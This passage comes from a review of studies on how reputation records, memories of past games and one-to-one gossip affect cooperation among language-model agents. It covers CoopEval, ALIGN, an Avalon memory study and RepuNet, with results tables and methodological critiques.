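| Reputation, partner's own actions only | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.80 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of these arrangements can sustain full cooperation among sufficiently patient agents, although their proof for the simpler record uses a weaker definition of equilibrium. The low scores for reputation must therefore come from how the models used it.

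Part of the trouble was that all models except Gemini defected at least half of the time before anyone had a record, both in the public goods game and in a pricing game where agents could undercut each other. Agents then defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. An agent that refused to cooperate with a defector was itself recorded as defecting, so distrust could spread through the group, as it does under image scoring.

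Agents also failed to reward good behaviour. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. A self-interested agent has little reason to build a good record if having one makes others cooperate with it less.

Agents did slightly worse with the fuller record, even though it showed whether a partner had defected against an honest agent or a cheat. Tewolde suggests that the extra information may have acted as clutter, and that the agents had no way to agree on how to interpret a history. When agents explained their decisions under reputation, 58 per cent of the explanations mentioned uncertainty about what others intended or would do.

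Two further tests in the prisoner's dilemma suggest that agents found the records hard to use. Agents cooperated more when they saw fewer past rounds, which fits the idea that the extra history was clutter. They also cooperated more when the game was less likely to continue, even though that makes a good reputation less valuable.

Zhu and colleagues' agents in ALIGN cooperated far more than those in *CoopEval*, but they played under easier conditions. In *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cooperates gives up 1 and its partner gains 2, so cooperation can be sustained only if the discount factor is at least 0.5. The chance of another round, which acts as the discount factor, was 0.8. In ALIGN, the minimum was 0.2 and the discount factor was 0.99. The ALIGN agents also ran on copies of one model, which makes it easier to guess what others will do, and they received written judgements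 instead of bare histories. Cooperation fell when ALIGN's signals had no agreed meaning, which supports Tewolde's view that agents need a shared way of reading a record.

*CoopEval* tests more recent models than ALIGN, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash from late 2025, and it mixes models as an open market would, so its low score for reputation is a better guide to such a market than ALIGN's high cooperation rates. But as Tewolde stresses, the study compares particular designs, and a reputation system with an explicit assessment rule might do better.

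The study also leaves open whether reputation would improve as owners switched to more successful models. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated this switch, the scores for repetition, mediation and contracts rose to about 1. They could not run the same simulation for reputation because its results could not be broken down into matches between particular models.

### Memories of earlier games

In *CoopEval*, agents see histories of simple moves. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026) gives GPT-5.1 agents a richer history. They play the board game Avalon, in which a few players secretly work for the evil side and try to make the group's missions fail. The agents discuss whom to send on a mission and vote on each team.

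At the end of each game, every agent learns which side everyone was on. It then writes notes on how well it played and what it noticed about each of the others, and it keeps these notes for later games. An agent can therefore start a new game knowing, for example, that Bob was evil last time and how he behaved when he was lying.

This design shows how reputations form when the truth is always revealed, which a market can't guarantee. Avalon's ordinary rules also assign roles by chance and expect evil players to deceive the others, so Bob's lies in the last game are evidence of how he plays, not of a general tendency to cheat. In a market, buyers have a better reason to avoid a seller that lied about its last job.

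### Gossip that goes to one listener

The public log in ALIGN is very different from a network in which each agent hears only from its neighbours. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, a different team from the one that built LR2, come closer to such a network with a system called RepuNet. Its 20 agents start without any links. After two agents have dealt with each other:

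1. Each writes a short description of the other's reputation and gives it a score between −1 and 1. It also updates its view of its own reputation.
2. Each decides whether to keep the other as a possible future partner.
3. An agent that feels strongly about how the other behaved can gossip about it to one listener of its choice.
4. The listener judges how credible the gossip is, partly from the gossiper's own reputation. It then updates its opinion of the agent concerned and may cut its link to that agent.

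Ren and colleagues tested RepuNet in three situations, mainly with GPT-4o Mini. The first was a prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector scores 5. In the second, residents decide whether to join an inconvenient energy-saving programme that benefits the whole community. In the third, one agent invests money with another, which can keep more of the proceeds than it promised.

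The table shows how often agents cooperated, joined the programme or completed an investment successfully in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

| Agents have | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy programme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputations and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

With reputations, cooperating agents formed dense clusters and left defectors isolated, a form of ostracism they had not been instructed to practise. Versions with Qwen3 Plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave similar results in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation was 95 per cent for both with RepuNet, against 10 and 25 per cent respectively without it.

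Zhu and colleagues criticise this study for including altruistic agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, Ren and colleagues told half of the agents they were altruistic and cooperative, and the other half they were rational and self-interested. The altruists can't explain the whole result, because cooperation fell to 9 per cent without RepuNet even though they were present. Even if the altruists always cooperated under RepuNet, the self-interested half would have had to cooperate about 86 per cent of the time to bring the average to 93, assuming both halves played equally often.

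But the altruists may have been necessary for cooperation to start, since agents can form a cluster of good partners only if some are good to begin with. The study therefore doesn't show that RepuNet would work among agents that all pursue their own profit.

Small changes in the set-up can also matter more than the reputation system. In Zhu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o Mini cooperated in 91 per cent of rounds without any reports, even though the prompt described every agent as self-interested. It cooperated 9 per cent of the time without RepuNet in Ren and colleagues' version, where half of the agents had altruistic descriptions. The payoffs, prompts and number of rounds all differed, so neither figure measures GPT-4o Mini's natural level of cooperation.

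Once agents had reputations, gossip added only 2 to 4 percentage points, about the size of the error margins. As with the learning agents in *Gossip Agents*, most of the benefit came from having reputations. Gossip may have added little because RepuNet's agents seldom used it to warn each other. In the energy programme, about 90 per cent of the gossip was positive. Language models also preferred rewards to punishments in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' public goods game, so they may generally be reluctant to criticise.

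Praise can do little in this system. A listener can cut a link after a bad report, but it can't form a link to an agent it has never met, however good the report. Gossip therefore can't help a newcomer get its first job, which is one of the main things an honest newcomer would need it for.

Gossip may help more in a large market than it did in RepuNet. RepuNet's agents could judge partners by their own dealings with them, and gossip added little. Buyers who rarely deal with the same seller twice would depend much more on what others told them. Among agents that kept no reputations, gossip raised cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from 9 to 46 per cent, but that figure has an error margin of 21 points. In the investment game, the margin was 34 points on an average of 26 per cent, too wide to show whether gossip alone helped.
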